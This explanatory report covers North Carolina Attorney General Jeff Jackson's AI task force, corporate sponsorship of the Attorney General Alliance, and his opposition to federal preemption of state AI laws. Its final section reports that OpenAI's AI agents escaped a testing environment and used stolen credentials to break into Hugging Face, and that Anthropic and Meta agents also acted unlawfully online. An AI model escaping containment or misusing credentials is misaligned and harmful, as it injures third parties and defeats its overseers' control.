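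Most of the alliance's revenue comes from corporate sponsors. The Attorney General Alliance's *Sponsorship* requires companies to be sponsors to take part in the alliance's meetings and events. In 2023, sponsorship prices started at $20,000 a year for three event registrations and rose to $150,000 or more for 30, according to a brochure from the Attorney General Alliance (2025). Sponsors could also suggest working groups and white papers. Delaware, by comparison, pays $6,500 a year to be a member.

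The sponsors in 2023 included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as Meta and TikTok, both of which North Carolina has sued. OpenAI wasn't on the list. It is unclear whether OpenAI has paid since then, or whether the sponsorship rule applies to the task force. But Maestas, who led the discussion at the task force's first meeting, is also the alliance's contact for prospective sponsors.

The alliance's best-known critic is Chris Toth, who ran the National Association of Attorneys General until June 2022. In his retirement letter, he accused the alliance of selling access to lobbyists and corporate patrons, according to Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* (2022). Toth had a motive to criticize the alliance because the two groups compete, and he named no company or investigation. Still, under the alliance's own rules, companies do pay to attend its meetings.

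The alliance's trips have also drawn criticism. ABC News' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip* covers a 2024 trip to France, partly funded by corporate and lobbyist money, that coincided with the Paris Olympics. The alliance said 26 attorneys general were going and the Games weren't on the itinerary. Neither Jackson nor Brown was attorney general yet.

Companies also give money to the two parties' campaign groups for attorneys general, which are separate from the alliance. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, found that OpenAI had given $200,000 to the Democratic group and $75,000 to the Republican one since the start of 2025. Microsoft gave the Democratic group $52,500. OpenAI's first gift to the Democratic group came in April 2025, after Jackson's election, so it can't have helped him win. The gifts haven't protected OpenAI much, since Florida's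 Republican attorney general sued it about a year after it gave to his party's group.

### Writing safeguards with a company under investigation

By June 2026 OpenAI was both a partner in the task force and under investigation by a coalition of attorneys general. The coalition had subpoenaed documents on topics including the company's treatment of minors, the main subject of the planned safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was cooperating and intended to "engage constructively" with the attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

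One can object that enforcers shouldn't write standards with a company they may have to sue. OpenAI could steer the safeguards toward measures it already has, such as the parental controls it introduced two months before the launch. If Jackson later sued, OpenAI's lawyers could tell the judge that the company had followed standards his own task force had approved. That wouldn't make a deceptive advertisement legal, but it could spare OpenAI civil penalties, since the company could plausibly say it didn't know it was breaking the law.

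The reply is that attorneys general need the companies' knowledge and can get it without giving up any powers. Lawyers in Raleigh can't work out on their own how reliably a chatbot can detect that a user is a child, or how many harmless conversations a stricter filter would block. Jackson and Brown have not publicly promised not to sue the companies they are working with, and Brown himself raised the possibility of litigation at the first meeting.

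The states do need the companies' knowledge, but the Meta settlement suggests a better way to get it. The states negotiated the settlement's detailed rules after obtaining Meta's internal documents and after a trial had begun. In the task force, OpenAI and Microsoft choose what to share, and they lose little if the work stalls.

It is harder to tell whether the partnership has made the chairs reluctant to use their powers. Their states haven't sued OpenAI, but most states without such a partnership haven't either. A better test would be whether Jackson and Brown send OpenAI detailed public demands like those they sent xAI.

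For now, nobody can show that the companies have weakened the safeguards, because there are none to examine. The companies have still benefited from a year of being publicly associated with a child safety effort, without having to commit to anything specific. Jackson and Brown could answer much of the objection by publishing a draft, along with the names of the companies that worked on it and what each pays the alliance. Parents and independent researchers could then judge whether the safeguards require anything the companies weren't already doing.

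## Jackson's case against overriding state AI laws

Nearly all of Jackson's power over AI companies comes from state law, which federal law can override. Since May 2025 he has opposed a federal moratorium, a ban proposed for a defense bill, an executive order and a children's safety bill, each of which threatened state rules in a different way.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can pass a statute barring states from enforcing certain laws. It can also regulate a subject and leave judges to strike down state laws that conflict with the federal rules, for instance because a company can't obey both. Or it can deny a grant to states that keep laws it dislikes.

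A president can't override state AI laws alone. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and its legal force must come from the president's powers under the Constitution or an existing statute. He can have the Justice Department sue a state, but a judge decides whether the state's law is invalid. He can tell agencies to attach conditions to grants, but only where Congress has left them that choice.

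### The law on AI-made sexual images

North Carolina has few AI laws to lose. MultiState's *North Carolina*, a policy overview, describes a legislature that has yet to take up AI broadly. The main exception is House Bill 591 of 2024, the law Jackson's office cites most often. Ted Davis, a Republican, introduced it, and it passed unanimously, according to the Carolina Journal. It did three things:

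- extended the crimes of sexually exploiting a minor to cover AI-generated material
- extended the "revenge porn" statute to AI-altered images that attempt to depict an identifiable person
- made it a felony to extort someone by threatening to disclose a private sexual image

All three punish the person who makes or shares the image, or who makes the threat. They don't regulate how a company builds or sells an AI model, so a federal ban on AI regulation is less likely to apply to the law than Jackson's warnings suggest.

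### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the budget bill. The first version would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems for ten years, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. That version included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

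On May 16, Jackson joined 39 other attorneys general in a letter opposing the move to prohibit states from enforcing AI laws. In the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Opposes Move to Prohibit States from Enforcing AI* (2025), he said that people would use AI "to commit crimes and scam people" and that Washington shouldn't stop states from protecting the public. His office warned that prosecutors might be unable to enforce House Bill 591.

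The warning was plausible when he gave it, but the bill's text soon changed. The House Rules Committee exempted any law that "carries a criminal penalty," according to *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). The version that the House passed by 215 to 214 on May 22 would therefore not have overridden House Bill 591.

Two weeks later, the Senate Commerce Committee's version dropped the exemption for criminal laws and required states to pause their AI rules to receive federal broadband money, according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025). So Jackson had some basis for worrying about the North Carolina laws he described to CNN that June as "more in the criminal realm." But even under the Senate text, the state could have argued that a ban on extorting people with sexual images regulates extortion, not AI.

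The risk to Chapter 75, the consumer protection law behind most of Jackson's technology cases, was harder to judge. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the House text, which protected "generally applicable" laws that treat AI like other systems with comparable functions. That should have covered a suit over a chatbot company's false advertising. But the drafters joined three conditions with "and," and one of them, that the law's main purpose be to make AI easier to deploy, was one no consumer protection law could meet. Haykel reads the conditions as separate exemptions, which is probably what Congress meant, but a company facing a suit would have argued that a law had to meet all three.

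The moratorium would clearly have blocked civil rules written for AI, such as the chatbot bills in North Carolina's legislature. Under the House version, a state could have kept such a rule by making violations a crime, so a proposal meant to lighten regulation would have encouraged states to use prosecution instead of fines. Jackson told CNN that his "larger concern" was losing the power to respond to future abuses, and the moratorium's text supported that concern.

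The moratorium also had a constitutional weakness. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to regulate. A valid preemption law must restrict private parties or give them rights. The moratorium's defenders could have argued that it gave AI companies a right to be free of state rules, much as an earlier statute did for airlines. A federal law that imposed real duties on AI companies would be easier to defend.

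Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz tried to save the provision by cutting it to five years. According to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), only a new $500 million in federal funding would have depended on compliance. Their draft protected state laws on deceptive practices, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness, provided they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden," as Reason quotes it. On its face, this exception covered both House Bill 591 and Chapter 75, but it would also have let companies argue in each case about what counts as an undue burden.

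Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Jackson's office later said the attorneys general had "successfully defeated" the proposal. They helped, but so did other opponents, and Blackburn's change of mind probably mattered more than any letter. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

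### Landlords' lobbyists

Jackson had a more immediate reason to be suspicious of the moratorium. Groups representing defendants in his rent-pricing suit had lobbied on it, according to Port City Daily's *AG Jackson cites deepfakes, rental price fixing in opposition to ban*. The National Multifamily Housing Council, which represents RealPage and several of the landlords, reported lobbying for the moratorium in its disclosure for the first quarter of 2025. The National Apartment Association, whose members include RealPage and the landlord Greystar, reported lobbying on AI and housing in a disclosure covering $610,000 of spending.

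That quarter ended about six weeks before the committee published its text, so the disclosures don't show that the landlords' groups shaped the wording. The moratorium also wouldn't have ended the whole RealPage case, because it applied only to state law and the suit relies partly on the federal Sherman Act. The groups had more to gain from blocking new laws. Officials in dozens of states and cities had proposed bans on setting rents by algorithm, and a ten-year moratorium could have blocked enforcement of those bans.

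### The defense bill

The idea returned in November 2025, when President Trump asked Congress to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Congress has to pass that bill every year, so a measure that might fail on its own has a better chance of passing as part of it.

This time Jackson helped lead the opposition. On November 25, he, Derek Brown of Utah, John Formella of New Hampshire and Letitia James of New York led a letter from 36 attorneys general. Jackson said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) that Congress can't fail to create safeguards "and then block the states from stepping up." His office again cited North Carolina's measures on AI-made child pornography,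 revenge porn and sextortion.

The coalition was responding to news reports about what lawmakers might add to the defense bill, so it couldn't say whether the ban would include an exemption. House Bill 591 would have been safe under a ban like the one the House had passed, but at greater risk under the Senate committee's June version. Congress removed the ban from the defense bill in December, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

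### The executive order and the AI Litigation Task Force

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to pressure states over their AI laws. The order itself doesn't "preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law," as the law firm Baker Botts (2026) put it. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and make states that have them ineligible for some of the roughly $21 billion left in a broadband program. The Justice Department was to challenge state laws in court, and on January 9 it set up the AI Litigation Task Force to do so, which is unrelated to Jackson's own AI Task Force.

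In a statement the next day, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2025), Jackson said the order "gets the sequence backward" because it tries to block state protections in the hope that Congress will act later.

The order says that the president's advisers should not ask Congress to preempt state laws on child safety. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) shows that this exemption applies to the planned recommendation for legislation. The exemption doesn't limit which state laws the Justice Department can challenge.

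The Justice Department began with Colorado, whose law required developers to guard against "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unfair treatment of people by AI systems. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being and had repealed it by July, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Some Coloradans had wanted to amend the law before xAI sued, so the federal challenge was not the only reason for the repeal.

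Minnesota is a closer test for North Carolina. Its 2026 law lets the state fine companies whose AI tools make nude images of real people, and so requires much of what Jackson's coalition had asked xAI to do voluntarily in January. xAI sued, and the Justice Department supported the company in a filing that relied on the executive order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department's lawyers objected that the law defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does and would cover an AI-made picture of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool."

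The objection has some force, but on September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction, so Minnesota can enforce the law while the case proceeds. He called the law a response to "undisputed harm" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

House Bill 591 should be even safer from a legal challenge. It punishes the user who makes or spreads an image, while Minnesota's law fines the company that supplies the tool, so xAI has much less reason to challenge it. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have challenged any North Carolina AI law. But if North Carolina passed a law like Minnesota's, it could expect a similar lawsuit.

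### The KIDS Act

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, H.R. 7757, complicates Jackson's argument about sequence because it would create federal rules while removing state ones. On June 3, 2026, he and 43 other attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the bill.

The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Opposes Federal Bill* (2026) lists Jackson's objections to the bill. The bill would override state laws on online harms to children, including those covering social media, obscenity, gaming platforms and AI chatbots. It states that platforms have no legal duty to protect children and do not have to verify ages. Its AI rules exempt chat functions that are "incidental" to a platform's main purpose, so they might not cover a chatbot built into a social network. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but the federal government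 could intervene in every case.

Jackson said North Carolina already had laws that hold technology companies accountable for harming children, and that the federal bill would "wipe them out and replace them with almost nothing." That may be too strong, because the law he has used against Meta and TikTok is Chapter 75, and a judge might find that such a general law survives. Every company he sued over harm to children would still argue that the federal act had displaced his claim. The federal bill is less likely to displace House Bill 591 because it mainly concerns what platforms owe children, although its preemption of obscenity laws could give defendants an argument.

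Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill. On November 4, 2026, 45 attorneys general were still pressing Congress to protect children online, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

### A patchwork or nothing

Jackson made his fullest case against overriding state AI laws in a CNN interview, which the North Carolina Department of Justice reprinted in *ICYMI* (2025). He thought the alternative to state rules was no rules at all, though he said a choice between fifty sets of state rules and one national set would raise "a legitimate question."

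He based this on his term in the House, where he saw members file dozens of narrow AI bills. He said Republican leaders had made clear that no AI bill would pass. When the interviewer pointed out that Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, Jackson also cited Congress's failures on privacy and social media. The act shows that Congress can sometimes deal with a specific abuse, so his prediction of "literally nothing" went too far.

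Jackson concedes a good deal to his opponents. In his statement on the executive order, he said that America needs to lead on AI and that "overregulation has risks." In Axios' *Q&A with North Carolina attorney general Jeff Jackson* (2025), he said he was "sympathetic" to the argument that small companies struggle to follow many different state laws.

That argument is serious. A start-up selling software that screens job applicants would have to follow Illinois's rules on AI in hiring, and would have had to meet Colorado's requirements for notices and bias audits. A company with ten employees can't pay lawyers to track fifty legislatures, as Google can. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing that "costly, contradictory regulation is a surefire recipe for destroying a technological revolution." Even Haykel, whose organization warned against the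 moratorium, accepts that preemption could spare small firms these costs and help American companies compete abroad.

The executive order also argues that some states in effect regulate beyond their borders. A developer usually wants to sell one model nationwide, so it may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. People in North Carolina would then live under rules written by California legislators they can't vote out. The administration also wants "global AI dominance," and its supporters fear that money and time spent on compliance will help China catch up. Jackson told CNN that concern about overregulating a new technology was "perfectly reasonable" but didn't justify a decade without safeguards.

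OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have all called for national standards, according to Carrier Management (2025). Jackson also wants Congress to act, but he disagrees with them about what should happen until it does. The moratorium's supporters said a pause would give Congress room to write a law. Jackson expects a pause to become permanent, and the companies' incentives support his view. A company facing fifty sets of state rules has good reason to press Congress for a single national law, but once Congress has blocked the state rules, the company can do better by lobbying against any law.

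Events in 2026 gave this view some support, because federal proposals to impose real duties on developers appeared while state laws were still in force. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Trahan had attacked the 2025 moratorium as a gift to technology executives. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

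The House draft comes closest to the bargain Jackson has described, though he has no known public position on it. It would put federal duties in place when state powers ended, and neither House Bill 591 nor an ordinary deception suit targets the development of a model. "Let's see Congress actually pass a national AI framework, then let's talk," Jackson said in December 2025, but he didn't say what the framework would have to contain. His opposition to the KIDS Act shows that he wouldn't accept just any federal law.

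### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026, Jackson and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development itself. A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, prompted the request. Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, and within a week OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were responsible. The agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that some of their agents had also done dangerous and unlawful things on the open internet.

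The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes it for failing. A model trained this way can learn to take reckless shortcuts if they help it finish the task. The coalition said any federal law should include:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
- government-led investigation of incidents, with public findings
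- experienced safety leaders whose decisions don't depend on profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal rules

Jackson signed this letter, but nothing suggests that he led it, and the wording is the coalition's. The letter goes well beyond his earlier concerns. In 2025 he talked mostly about people who misuse AI, such as scammers and extortionists, and about chatbots that harm children. OpenAI's agents, however, stole Hugging Face's credentials without being told to, and the coalition was worried about dangers to banks, infrastructure and national security.

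Lawsuits filed after the harm is done are poorly suited to those dangers, and North Carolina can't negotiate with China about the pace of AI development. So it makes sense for Jackson to ask the federal government for these things, and doing so is consistent with his complaint that Congress does too little.

The demand on preemption is harder to reconcile with his earlier statements. In 2025 he suggested that he would discuss giving up state rules once Congress had passed a national framework. The September letter rules that out, however good the framework is. Federal law could set a minimum and let states go further, as many environmental laws do, which would protect North Carolinians if the federal rules were weak. But a start-up would still have to deal with fifty states' rules, a problem Jackson had said he was sympathetic to.

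Jackson had less Republican support for this letter. Brown, his Republican partner in Utah, didn't sign it. Neither did the attorneys general of Tennessee, South Carolina, Ohio, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi or Idaho, who had all joined the defense bill letter ten months earlier. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond appears to be the only Republican state attorney general who signed.
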